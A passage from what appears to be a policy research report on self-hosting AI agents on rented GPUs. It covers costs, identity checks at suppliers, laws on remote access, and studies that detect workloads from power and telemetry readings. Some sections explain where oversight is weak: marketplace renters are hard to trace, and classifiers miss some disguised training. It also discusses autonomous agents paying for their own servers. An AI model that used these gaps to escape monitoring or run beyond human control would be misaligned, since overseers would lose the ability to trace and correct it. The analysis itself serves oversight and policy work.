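Renting the H100 for that hour cost $2.74 at October's transaction price, about 30% less than the API bill, or $3.92 at November's advertised median, about the same as the bill. So an operator who keeps the GPU fully loaded can match a cheap API host or do somewhat better. The Clarifai post is undated and token prices have tended to fall, so the current API price could well be lower, which would make renting less favourable.

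### Why a lone agent wastes most of a GPU

To generate one token, a GPU has to read the model's active parameters from its memory. Reading them takes most of the time, while the processors that do the arithmetic are largely idle. If several requests are waiting, the GPU can read the parameters once and use them to produce a token for each. This is called batching, and it is the main reason API hosts can charge so little. They combine requests from many customers, who do not all need to be active at the same moment.

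Signal65's *AI On-Premises* (2025) measured the effect for gpt-oss-120b on one H200, with inputs about as long as the answers. The next table adds the cost at the November median of $4.61 an hour and what an API host would charge for the same hour's input and output at the split prices above.

| Requests at once | Output tokens per second, each | Output tokens per second, total | Rent per million output tokens | API charge for an hour of this work |
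|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 188 | 188 | $6.81 | $0.31 |
| 8 | 99 | 792 | $1.62 | $1.29 |
| 32 | 59 | 1,888 | $0.68 | $3.05 |
| 64 | 44 | 2,816 | $0.45 | $4.51 |
| 128 | 31 | 3,968 | $0.32 | $6.26 |

With one request at a time, the operator pays $4.61, about fifteen times the 31 cents an API host would charge for the same work. With 128 requests at once, the GPU produces 21 times as many tokens for the same rent, but each request runs at a sixth of the speed. The first token then takes about three and a half seconds to arrive, compared with a tenth of a second when a request runs alone.

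Renting breaks even at about 65 simultaneous requests running day and night. At the lowest H200 price in Sarı's index, $2.09, about 16 would be enough. A company with many staff or a large fleet of agents could keep up that load, but a person with one agent could not.

Older GPUs show a similar pattern. In the test *NVIDIA A100 80GB PCIe (2x)* (2025), two A100s ran the same model at 97 tokens a second for one request and 1,674 for 128 requests. Real agents average fewer tokens a second than a continuous stream of requests, because they spend part of their time waiting for a web page to load or a program to finish.

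### Break-even utilisation

For a model server, the simplest way to measure utilisation is to divide the tokens that it produces by the tokens that it would produce if it were always full. In the Signal65 test, a single agent that never paused would reach about 5%. Renting becomes cheaper than an API host when

utilisation > hourly rent ÷ API charge for a full hour's work

For gpt-oss-120b on an H100, the API charge for a full hour is $3.94 under the assumptions above. The break-even point therefore depends heavily on how the operator rents:

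| Type of H100 price | Price per hour | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand median less the typical spot discount, November | $2.11 | 54% |
| One-year contract, March | $2.35 | 60% |
| Actual rentals at specialist clouds, October | $2.74 | 70% |
| Reserved median, November | $3.26 | 83% |
| On-demand median, November | $3.92 | Almost 100% |

The cheaper prices come with conditions that make high utilisation harder to achieve. A spot instance may disappear during a job, and an operator on a one-year contract pays through nights, holidays and quiet months. On-demand rental lets the operator switch the machine off, which saves money if the work comes in bursts, but at the median price even a fully used GPU is no cheaper than an API host.

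For Kimi K3, a more useful figure is the API price above which renting becomes cheaper. Eight B300s at the November median cost $74.56 an hour, or about $53,700 for a 30-day month. At full load, that works out to $0.43 per million tokens, input and output combined. At a quarter of capacity, renting would be cheaper only if an API host charged an average of more than $1.70 per million tokens. At a tenth of capacity, the threshold is about $4.26.

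For a single agent, renting breaks even only at a far higher API price. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists 220 output tokens a second for Kimi K3 on B300s with one user. At that speed, renting eight GPUs costs about $94 per million output tokens, even if the agent never pauses. An API host would also bill for input. If the agent reads nine tokens for each one it writes, as in the blend CoreWeave describes, renting breaks even at an average API price of $9.41 per million tokens. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis, whose staff are heavy users of the closed coding agent Claude Code, was paying about $5.

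Renting GPUs can still make sense for an operator who has lost access to the cheaper API hosts, if the operator can cover the total bill. An RTX 5090, which can hold a compressed version of Qwen3.8-27B, costs about $518 a month at the November median. The blog-writing agent that Qu and colleagues describe could have paid for that from its reported earnings of about $857 a month, if a model of this size could do the same work. An H100 would cost it $2,822 a month at the November median, and a server for Kimi K3 is too expensive for most individuals.

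High GPU prices also affect API hosts, because many of them rent their machines. In November, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported that such companies were finding it harder to get enough capacity and some had started to buy chips. A shortage can therefore raise token prices too, but a host that keeps its GPUs busy can spread the increase over many more tokens than a lone renter can.

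### Set-up time, storage and labour

Rental charges usually start before the model produces its first token. Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of weights take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second. Renting sixteen H200s for that long at the November median price would cost $256. At ten gigabits per second, the download takes 21 minutes and costs about $26. An operator who often moves or restarts the server pays for this time on each occasion, unless the weights are already in storage nearby.

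Storing a model's weights costs little. At an assumed price of $0.07 per gigabyte a month, a copy of Kimi K3 would cost about $109 a month, and a small model would cost less than $5. An operator could therefore keep a copy ready while using an API host for everyday work, and rent GPUs only if the host ends the service.

Labour is harder to estimate because a server's speed depends so much on its configuration. AI-Radar's *Qwen 3.5 27B* describes a group of eight-GPU machines on which four changes raised each machine's speed from 9,500 to 95,000 tokens a second. The most important change was to have the model predict several tokens ahead and then check them together. Another was to cut the context from 131,000 tokens to 4,000, which would make the server useless for most agents, so an agent's operator could not expect the whole tenfold gain.

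Rented machines can also have faults. In *RTX 6000 research*, eordano tested open-weight models on two rented workstation GPUs and had to turn off direct communication between the cards and one of the serving program's optimisations before the program would work.

Self-hosting costs the most per token when a model is new. When DeepSeek V4 Pro came out, an AMD GPU could produce only 20 tokens a second with the serving software then available. SemiAnalysis measured 2,256 tokens a second on the same type of GPU 26 days later, after 31 sets of code changes. The software is free, so an operator who waits gets most of the improvement without doing the work. Someone who has to switch to a new model in its first week may pay many times more per token.

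Suppose an operator spends ten hours a month on this work and values the time at $100 an hour. The monthly cost of one H100 at $2.74 an hour then rises from $1,973 to $2,973. An API host would charge $2,835 for the monthly output of a fully used GPU, so renting can no longer break even. With eight H100s and the same ten hours, the break-even utilisation rises only from 70% to 74%. Hobbyists may not count their own time as a cost, and coding agents can now do much of the configuration, so the labour cost of a simple set-up may be much lower.

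## Provider rules and laws: what a renter has to prove

An operator who can afford a GPU also needs a supplier that will open an account. The US Department of Commerce asked in 2021 how cloud companies checked their customers and received 21 responses. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, summarises them. Companies collected no standard set of details before opening an account, but they normally required little more than an email address and a payment method. The responses are five years old and cover ordinary web servers as well as GPUs, so they are only a baseline.

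A payment card is a weak identity check. The issuing bank has usually verified the holder, and investigators can ask the bank for the name. But the supplier sees only that the payment went through, and a stolen card identifies the wrong person.

### Sign-up checks by type of supplier

The next table shows what each type of supplier usually requires renters to prove. Individual companies differ, and any of them may ask for more if they suspect fraud.

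| Supplier | Usually enough to open an account | When the supplier tends to ask for more |
|---|---|---|
| API host | Email address and payment method | For higher usage limits or the most capable models |
| Hyperscaler | Email address, phone number and payment card | When a new customer first wants large GPUs |
| Specialist cloud | Email address and payment card, for hourly rental | For long contracts and large clusters |
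| GPU marketplace | Email address and a payment by card or cryptocurrency | When a payment is disputed or someone reports abuse |

API hosts often rely on usage limits that rise with a customer's history. OpenAI, for example, has long raised its limits as an account ages and spends more. In 2025, it also began requiring a government-issued ID from organisations before they could use some of its most advanced models through its API.

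Hyperscalers such as Amazon and Google have also generally capped the number of large GPUs that a new account can start, often at zero, until the customer requests more and the company approves. A specialist cloud has a different reason to vet customers. If it borrows against a one-year contract, it needs to know that the customer exists and can pay.

Limits based on a customer's payment history can delay the fallback even if the GPU supplier doesn't check documents, because an operator who has just lost access to an API host is often new to the supplier.

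Published rules show what a supplier may ask for, but not how often it asks, how many applicants it turns away or whether its staff would notice a forged document. Checks may also be stricter when demand is high, because a cloud company that has sold out, as many had in March 2026, loses less by refusing a doubtful customer than a company with idle servers does. Measuring any of this would take test applications or figures on refusals, and suppliers rarely publish those figures.

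### Why marketplaces check hosts more closely than renters

GPU marketplaces check hosts more closely than renters. On Vast.ai, a large marketplace, new hosts create an account and verify their identity, then sign a hosting agreement before installing the software and listing a machine, according to *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*. The same steps apply to someone with a single server at home. Professional data centres can apply for an extra trust label, which also gives their listings a better position.

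For renters, the known requirements are mostly about payment. In *Vast.ai*, a review for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report that customers can pay by credit card or through the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase or Crypto.com. They mention no identity check on renters, but this is weak evidence that there is none, because they were reviewing the quality of the service and might not have mentioned one.

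The difference arises because a marketplace pays its hosts but collects money from renters. It may need to know who its hosts are for tax and anti-money-laundering purposes. A dishonest host could also take payment for a machine that doesn't work, or look at what renters run on it. A renter normally pays in advance, so the marketplace risks little beyond a disputed card payment. These checks therefore mainly protect the marketplace and its customers from bad hosts, and do much less to protect outsiders from a renter.

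Renters don't learn much about hosts either. Nanos and colleagues found that Vast.ai gives each data centre an ID number but generally discloses only its country. Their first test instance was in Czechia, and they had to look up its network address to guess which company ran it. It was a container, an isolated part of a machine that shares the host's operating system. They called Vast.ai's reliability unpredictable and gave the service a Bronze rating, the lowest at which they still directly recommend a supplier. They concluded that it mainly suits hobbyists and individual developers.

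This arrangement makes it harder to trace a self-hosted agent. Someone who complains about an agent's behaviour usually starts with the network address of its server, which leads to the host. The host doesn't know who the renter is and has to refer the complaint to the marketplace. The marketplace may have only an email address and a payment record for the renter.

RunPod, another GPU supplier, has started to move away from independent hosts. Its Secure Cloud runs in professional data centres, and its Community Cloud runs on independent hosts' machines. McKeag announced in *An update on the Community Cloud hosting application process* that RunPod would accept no new Community Cloud hosts. Customers increasingly wanted infrastructure certified under standards such as HIPAA, the US law on health data, and SOC, a family of audits of a company's controls. Secure Cloud had also grown enough to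 offer the range of GPUs that customers needed. RunPod said that no incident had prompted the decision. Existing hosts can continue, and the company has set no date for closing Community Cloud.

RunPod's decision changes who may supply a machine but not the checks on renters. If other marketplaces did the same, more rented GPUs would be in data centres with a known operator, and complaints would reach a responsible company sooner. Commercial customers, concerned mainly with reliability and certification, brought about this change without any new law.

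### The US proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

In January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed requiring identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The effects of this and similar rules are easiest to see when each is applied to the same case, a renter who runs a self-hosted agent on a single server with eight H100s. The server has 640 GB of GPU memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 needs about 377 GB, so it would fit with room for long tasks.

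The proposal implements two presidential orders. Donald Trump's order of January 2021 called for identity checks on foreign customers, and Joe Biden's order of October 2023 added duties concerning foreign resellers and the training of large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that malicious foreign users rented American servers briefly and then moved quickly to new ones. Some rented from foreign resellers that might not record their customers' identities, which left investigators unable to identify them.

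The checks would apply to any American person or company that offers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented computing on which customers can run their own choice of software. The full text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, sets no minimum size and includes free trials, so even a single GPU instance would be covered. A typical API host would not be, because its customers send text to a model and can't install their own software. Someone who rents a GPU would therefore face more checks under the proposal than someone who sends the same requests to a hosted model.

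A provider would have to find out whether each new customer is a "US person". The term covers American citizens, permanent residents, companies organised in the United States and anyone located there. If the customer is a company, the provider would also have to check its beneficial owners, the people who control it or own at least 25% of it. If the customer and any beneficial owners are all US persons, the rest of the rule wouldn't apply.

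For a foreign customer, the provider would have to collect:

- a full name and address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- the means and source of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and phone number
- the network addresses from which the customer connects, with dates and times.

The provider would then verify the customer's identity through documents, other means, or both. It would have to set out in writing when it refuses an account, when it allows restricted use while checks continue, and when it closes an account it can't verify. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

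In the test case, an American renter would have to show only that they are a US person, while a renter in France, like any foreign customer, would have to provide all the details on the list. Americans would still face some identity check, because the provider can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone, and the text requires reasonable care with anyone who claims to be a US person.

The proposal would also require providers to report foreign customers who train certain large AI models, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the deadline as 15 days. An agent that only uses a finished model, such as GLM-5.2, would not trigger a report, however capable it is, because the proposal defines training as a process in which a model learns from data.

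The proposal defines a customer as an individual or an organisation, and an individual as a natural person. An AI agent is neither, so a person or organisation would have to hold the account for the self-sovereign agents that Qu and colleagues describe.

#### Resellers and marketplaces

An American company that resells cloud services would count as a provider and would have to run its own checks or agree to use its supplier's. This would apply to the AI start-ups that were subletting spare servers in late 2026. When a foreign company resells American cloud services, the original provider would have to make sure that the reseller also identifies its customers. If the reseller didn't correct a known failure, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

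This would close one gap that appears when machines change hands, since every company in the chain would need to know its own customers or rely on another's check. The proposal is harder to apply to marketplaces, which its definitions do not mention. Because the rental contract may be between the renter and the host, an American host with one gaming PC could count as a provider and have to write an identification programme. It would make more sense for the marketplace to check renters on behalf of all its hosts, but this would need to be explicit in a final rule.

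#### Status

Commerce does not appear to have finalised the proposal, almost three years after publishing it. A March 2025 copy of AGORA's listing describes it as proposed and not enacted. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the stated authority for the reports on AI training and weakened the basis for the duties on foreign resellers. Trump's own 2021 order still supports the core identity check. Until Commerce finalises the rule, it does not require American suppliers to identify the renter in the test case.

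### Export controls on rented GPUs

Other US measures start from export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China and certain other countries. For years, these controls did not cover renting them. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an official opinion from 2009, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent one in another country.

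#### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce clear authority to control this kind of access. The House of Representatives passed its version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. No vote has been reported on the Senate version, S. 3519. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, analysed the bill in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* while it was still before a Senate committee.

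The Senate text covers access to export-controlled items by a "foreign person of concern" through a cloud infrastructure service. The term includes the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, organisations located or headquartered in those countries, and people subject to their jurisdiction. It also applies to Hong Kong and Macau.

IAPS considers the Senate definition of a cloud service too narrow because it includes only IaaS. The bill would apply to a company that trains a model on rented bare servers, but not to one that trains it on a managed platform, where the provider runs more of the software. IAPS recommends including these platforms and any managed service on which a customer can train, fine-tune or operate an AI model. The House text appears to go further and cover software that customers use over the internet, which could give Commerce authority over access to hosted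 American models.

Under the Senate text's definition, Commerce could restrict a Chinese company that rents eight H100s to run an open-weight model, but it would gain no authority over the same company's use of that model through an API host. Under the House text's definition, it could probably restrict both. Neither version would itself require renters to prove anything. Commerce would first have to write a rule, and it could set the threshold far above eight GPUs.

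Commerce has already used other powers to restrict hosted models. It told Anthropic by letter that the company needed a licence to export or transfer Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals anywhere. According to IAPS, Anthropic shut down access to the models in response, although it was unclear whether the letter covered remote use. A similar letter about an open-weight model would have much less effect, because people abroad would already have copies.

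#### The rule of November 2026

Commerce has since restricted remote access without waiting for the Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, does this by controlling the chips that data centres use. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to an overseas data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau. If a data centre starts doing this after receiving the chips, its owner or operator may need a licence. The rule also requires data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers.

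Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant amount as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 can carry out about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so

one H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
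eight H100s: 8 × 15,800 ≈ 127,000

The server in the test case would reach about 1% of the threshold. The sixteen H200s that ran Kimi K3 would reach only about 2%, because an H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same processing speed. Reaching the full threshold would take around 760 H100s.

The threshold applies to a whole data centre, or to several that operate as one, which means that a large number of small Chinese customers could together reach it. A cautious operator may ask every corporate customer where its parent company is based. The rule changes nothing else for most renters of eight GPUs, and it doesn't require an American or French hobbyist to show an identity document.

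#### Voluntary reports

Two members of the House introduced a third measure, the Cloud Security Act, on 26 June 2026. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily tell Commerce when they suspect misuse of their services, according to the IANS news report *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The renter in the test case would not have to prove anything new. A provider's report would be less useful if the provider had never checked the customer's name.

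All these measures are aimed at rentals much larger than one self-hosted agent needs. IAPS cites reports that China may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, more than 80,000 times the hardware in the test case. A threshold that would stop rentals on that scale can be set high enough to exempt a single server, and there are good economic reasons to do so.

### Rules in the European Union and India

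The EU laws closest to this subject do not require a cloud company to identify the person who rents a GPU. The AI Act places duties on those who develop or deploy AI models and systems. The NIS2 Directive requires cloud providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents, but its identity rules apply to domain name registration. The Digital Services Act requires many online marketplaces to collect identity and payment details from traders who sell to consumers. If it applied to a GPU marketplace, it would require checks on hosts that act as traders but not on renters, which would reinforce the existing asymmetry between them.

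India has gone further. In April 2022, its computer emergency agency, CERT-In, directed data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private servers to record each customer's validated name, address and contact numbers, the rental dates, the network addresses used and the customer's purpose in hiring the service. Providers must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

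The Indian directions set no minimum amount of computing power and apply to renters of any nationality, so even someone renting one eight-GPU server would have to identify themselves. Investigators might also be able to compare the renter's stated purpose with their later behaviour, although a provider can't easily tell whether the stated purpose is true.

### Identity checks for frontier training

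Much of the recent debate about identity checks on GPU renters began with concern about training AI models. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who use enough computing power to develop a frontier model, meaning one at or near the limits of current capability. Providers would keep records on these customers and report those that posed a high risk.

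They argued that controlling access to rented chips has advantages over controlling sales. A government can do little about a chip once a buyer has it, but a cloud company can limit how much computing power a customer uses and suspend access at any time. Under the scheme, the government would also learn of sudden advances in AI before developers released the models.

Egan and Heim wanted a threshold that the government could change, set high enough to exempt most developers. A single server would fall far below it. Biden's 2023 order used a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. Eight H100s running at their peak of about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second would take about 400 years to reach that.

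The operator of a self-hosted agent, though, uses a model that someone else has already trained. Training requires thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, while running the finished model may require eight. A scheme that works well against secret frontier training can therefore miss every customer who rents GPUs as a fallback. Lowering its threshold to one server would also cover hospitals, universities and hobbyists.

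The next table applies each measure to the renter with eight H100s.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What this renter would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce identity proposal | Proposed in January 2024, no sign of a final rule | An American: that they are a US person. A foreigner: identity, address and source of payment |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House, no reported Senate vote | Nothing unless Commerce writes a rule under it |
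| Commerce rule on remote access | In force since 19 November 2026 | Usually nothing, though a company may have to say who owns it |
| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | Nothing |
| CERT-In directions | Issued in India in 2022 | Identity, address, contact details and purpose |
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Academic proposal from 2023 | Nothing, because one server is far below frontier scale |

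Of the three American bills and rules on remote access, only the November rule is in force, and it is not designed to identify small renters. The Commerce proposal would come closest to identifying them in the United States, but it would require little from Americans.

### Objections and replies

Identity rules raise a privacy concern because they would make cloud companies hold names, home addresses, payment details and connection records for many people who have done nothing wrong. Some commenters on the early outline of the Commerce proposal worried that it would conflict with European and Californian privacy law. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had tried to write the proposal so that such laws either did not protect the information or had exemptions that allowed its collection. The proposal would also require providers to restrict access to the records, and it suggests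 encrypting them.

That reply covers whether the checks are legal but not whether they are worth the loss of privacy. The case for the checks is stronger if suppliers record only identity and payment details. A law firm that runs its own model to protect client files can give a GPU supplier its name without revealing the files. But someone who risks punishment for their research or journalism may not be able to give even a name safely.

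Cost is another objection. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* (Slack, Duffy et al.) compares the proposed duties to those in the financial industry and calls them potentially burdensome. Many of the affected companies are much smaller than banks. Most members of i2Coalition, the trade group that wrote *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), are small or medium-sized businesses. Commerce estimated that the rule would directly affect about 25 main providers, but its upper estimate included almost 2,000 resellers, according to Morrison Foerster.

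The fixed cost of an identity check matters most for small rentals. If a check costs $1.50 and a host rents out an RTX 4090 for ten hours at $0.48 an hour, the check would cost almost a third of the $4.80 in revenue. Eight H100s at the November median of $3.92 an hour each bring in about $31 an hour, and the same check would cost less than 5% of one hour's revenue. A rule that applied only to larger machines would be much cheaper for the market overall, but it would exempt the gaming cards that can run a compressed Qwen3.8-27B.

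Commerce addresses the cost problem by giving providers flexibility. They could match their checks to their size and risks, and a reseller could use its supplier's programme. A company could also ask for an exemption if it had a good programme for preventing abuse. The exemption may not help the smallest firms much, because to qualify they would have to define warning signs, train staff where necessary, get approval from senior management and apply to the government.

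Some commenters argued that identity checks would fail because malicious users know how to avoid them. Banks face the same problem with false documents and front companies, and their experience suggests that checks can make abuse harder without ending it. The proposal partly accounts for this by asking providers to keep verifying customers after the first day. A check that doesn't stop an offender may still leave investigators with a payment record or a connection log. Identity checks would do little against someone whose identity is real and whose purpose looks ordinary.

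Commenters warned Commerce that limits on foreign users would send business to companies based in other countries. This warning applies especially to self-hosted agents, because an operator with eight GPUs and a stored copy of the weights can leave more easily than a company with thousands of GPUs on a long contract. In a related industry, several large VPN companies removed their physical servers from India after CERT-In extended its identity rules to VPNs, and they continued to serve Indian customers from elsewhere.

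International agreement would weaken this objection. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the proposed customer checks as an important step despite their limitations, but wanted Commerce to delay the requirement to report AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. The November export rule instead attaches US conditions to chips sent to data centres in other countries. That gives Washington influence over foreign suppliers that use American technology, but Commerce has so far used it only for large volumes of computing power and customers tied to particular countries. An operator elsewhere who wants one server can still look for a supplier in a country that requires no identity check.

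## Technical studies: what the provider can see

A supplier can use an identity check to find out who is renting a machine, but not what the renter does with it. How much the supplier can learn about that depends on how close the supplier is to the model.

An API host's machines have to process the text of every prompt, so encryption protects the prompt only until it reaches them. A GPU supplier knows the customer's account, sends the bill, carries the network traffic and can measure how heavily the GPUs are used.

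| What each party can observe | API host | Cloud company that rents out GPUs | Marketplace host | Marketplace company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payments | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prompts and answers | Yes, as part of the service | Only by looking inside | Only by looking inside | Not normally |
| The agent's other network traffic | No | Addresses, timing and volume | Addresses, timing and volume | Only what its software on the machine reports |
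| Power draw and GPU activity | Yes, but mixed with other customers' work | Yes | Yes | Only what its software on the machine reports |

In the third row, GPU suppliers have an advantage over API hosts. If an agent on a rented instance contacts thousands of unfamiliar servers in an hour, the supplier can see the connections, even if encryption hides what the agent sent. An API host would see the model's instruction to contact the servers, but not the connections.

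### Containers, virtual machines and bare metal

How easily a machine's owner can look inside an instance depends on how the owner divides up the machine. Marketplaces often use containers, which all share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. The kernel gives each container its own files, processes and network connections and hides those of other containers, but the owner controls the kernel.

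A container protects renters from one another much better than it protects them from the server's owner. If two renters have containers on the same server and one runs an agent, the other can't list the agent's processes or open its files, but the owner can do both with ordinary administrative commands. The owner could see that a model server was running, probably identify the model from the name of the weights folder, and read any logs the agent kept.

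A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. This separates renters more strongly, because a flaw in one renter's kernel doesn't directly expose the others. The owner still controls the hypervisor and can copy the virtual machine's disk or memory, though interpreting the copy takes more skill than opening a folder.

With bare-metal rental, the customer gets the whole computer, and no provider software normally runs beneath the operating system. The provider still controls the building, the network connection and usually a small management computer that can restart the server. To read the server's memory while it is running, the provider would generally need tampered firmware or special equipment.

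Disk encryption protects only stored files. A GPU can't run a model on encrypted weights, so the serving program has to decrypt them into memory, where the prompts and answers are also unencrypted.

### What contracts allow and what anyone watches

Vast.ai tells customers in its *Security FAQ* that containers separate them completely from other clients on the same machine, but that protection from providers "varies significantly". Certified data centres have extensive security, while individual hosts may have less formal measures.

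In *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, Vast.ai argues that hosts have "limited incentive" to look at client data because verified status takes time to earn, snooping would risk their reputation, and they would have to work out which data was worth stealing. This argument is reasonable for bulk theft by established hosts, but weaker for a new host with little reputation to lose or one that happens to notice a valuable key in a log file. Vast.ai also reports six years without a major incident, but a host that copied files from its own machine might leave no trace that a renter or the company could find.

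Vast.ai's *Data Processing Agreement* requires the company to keep customers' personal data confidential and use it only to provide the service, and its subcontractors must accept equivalent terms. Personal data would include a hospital's patient records but not necessarily an agent's code or a company's custom weights. Data-centre hosts sign an additional agreement with more protections, so a renter on a hobbyist's machine has less contractual protection as well as less physical security.

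RunPod's terms of March 2026 require users to secure, back up and encrypt their own data, according to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. These terms put much of the responsibility for a leak on the customer, but they don't stop a host that controls the kernel from reading the data.

There is little evidence about what suppliers actually monitor, and most of it concerns accounts. Vast.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows it to hold a customer's name, address, phone number, payment details and network address, compare accounts to find people using several identities, and give information to the authorities in response to a subpoena or when it suspects wrongdoing. These measures against fraud and crime do not require knowing what a GPU is computing. A supplier's technical ability to inspect a container is therefore poor evidence that anyone does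 so.

### Telling training from other work

Researchers have tried to identify what a GPU is doing without looking at the customer's code or data. Most of them want to enforce limits on training, so they look for the physical differences between training a model and running one (inference).

In inference, data passes forward through the model to produce an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, and an update, which applies those changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens uses roughly three times as much energy as processing them in inference. The update also changes the power draw recognisably because the GPU is moving data rather than calculating.

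*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier built to distinguish training from all other workloads, including inference, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. It uses nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari sampled these once a second in 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to servers with eight data-centre GPUs.

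In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and tested a classifier on models it had not seen. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same kind of sensor but trained a detector only on the operator's declared work, so that it could flag anything else.

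In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) searched the power use of whole data centres for the rhythm of large training runs, in which thousands of GPUs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated the power data.

| Study | What it separates | Main result |
|---|---|---|
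| Rahman and Tajdari | Training from all other work | 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Training, inference and non-AI work | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson | Declared work from undeclared training | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |
| Kimpson and colleagues | A large training run from inference across a facility | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms (simulated) |

These results hold up fairly well when someone tries to disguise training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 43–87% of the hardest cases, which used disguise methods it had not been trained on. Gargiulo and Kulp caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of their four disguises. For the fourth, they caught 48–88%, and an extra test raised this to at least 98%. Their disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

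Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate was about 3% on half-minute windows. If errors were spread evenly, a customer who never trained anything would trigger about 88 false flags in a day of continuous checking, so a provider would have to wait for several flags close together before acting. Kimpson's monitor, for example, raises an alarm only after flagging three of five consecutive windows. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work and caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds.

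Kimpson's approach suits a customer whose work is predictable. When the reference recordings left out idle time, the monitor's alarm stayed on for almost all of any idle period. Someone who rents a GPU by the hour may run a language model in the morning and render video in the afternoon, usually without declaring either.

The studies also assume that someone can collect trustworthy readings. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a cloud renter does not control the host system or the hardware, which helps the supplier. This argument applies best to containers. In a virtual machine with direct access to a GPU, or on bare metal, the driver that supplies most of the readings usually runs inside the renter's own system, so the supplier would need separate sensors.

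A marketplace company has the further problem that its readings come from machines other people own. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, proposes timed test calculations that show how heavily a GPU is being used even if nobody can trust its built-in counters. These tests don't show what the GPU is being used for. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power draw sets only a weak limit on how much undeclared computing could have taken place.

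A provider would learn little about a self-hosted agent from these methods. The agent uses an already trained model, so an accurate classifier would label its workload as inference, the same label it would give a customer-service chatbot or a hospital's note-taking system.

### Telling an agent from a chatbot

An API host can separate agents from people fairly directly. *SMetric* (2026) analyses two hours of traffic from a commercial coding-agent service on Alibaba's Bailian platform. Its dataset records each request's arrival time, session and turn number, and whether a human or the agent triggered it. The sessions had to be reconstructed afterwards because the requests carried no session label. The host could see the content of the requests but chose to store it only in scrambled form.

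A GPU supplier has to work from indirect signs. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) includes measurements of an H100 whose power draw rose when requests arrived and fell when they finished. *KAIROS* (2026) describes how agents alternate between using the model and waiting for tools, while their growing records take up more GPU memory. In the traces in *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026), an agent's first input was tens of thousands of tokens long, and later additions were only hundreds.

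A detector based on these patterns may be possible, but the three papers are about scheduling and electricity, and none of them tests one. Detection would be hard because a person who pauses to read a chatbot's answer also leaves a gap in GPU activity, and when a server handles dozens of requests at once, other requests fill the gaps from any one conversation.

In the closest anyone has come to a direct test, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded the encrypted traffic between users and 50 hosted agents for *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*. Plain conversation produced a fairly even flow of data, while web searches, image generation and running code each produced distinctive bursts and pauses. A classifier identified the type of behaviour with an F1 score of 0.924 and the particular agent with 0.866. F1 combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the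 share of its answers that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

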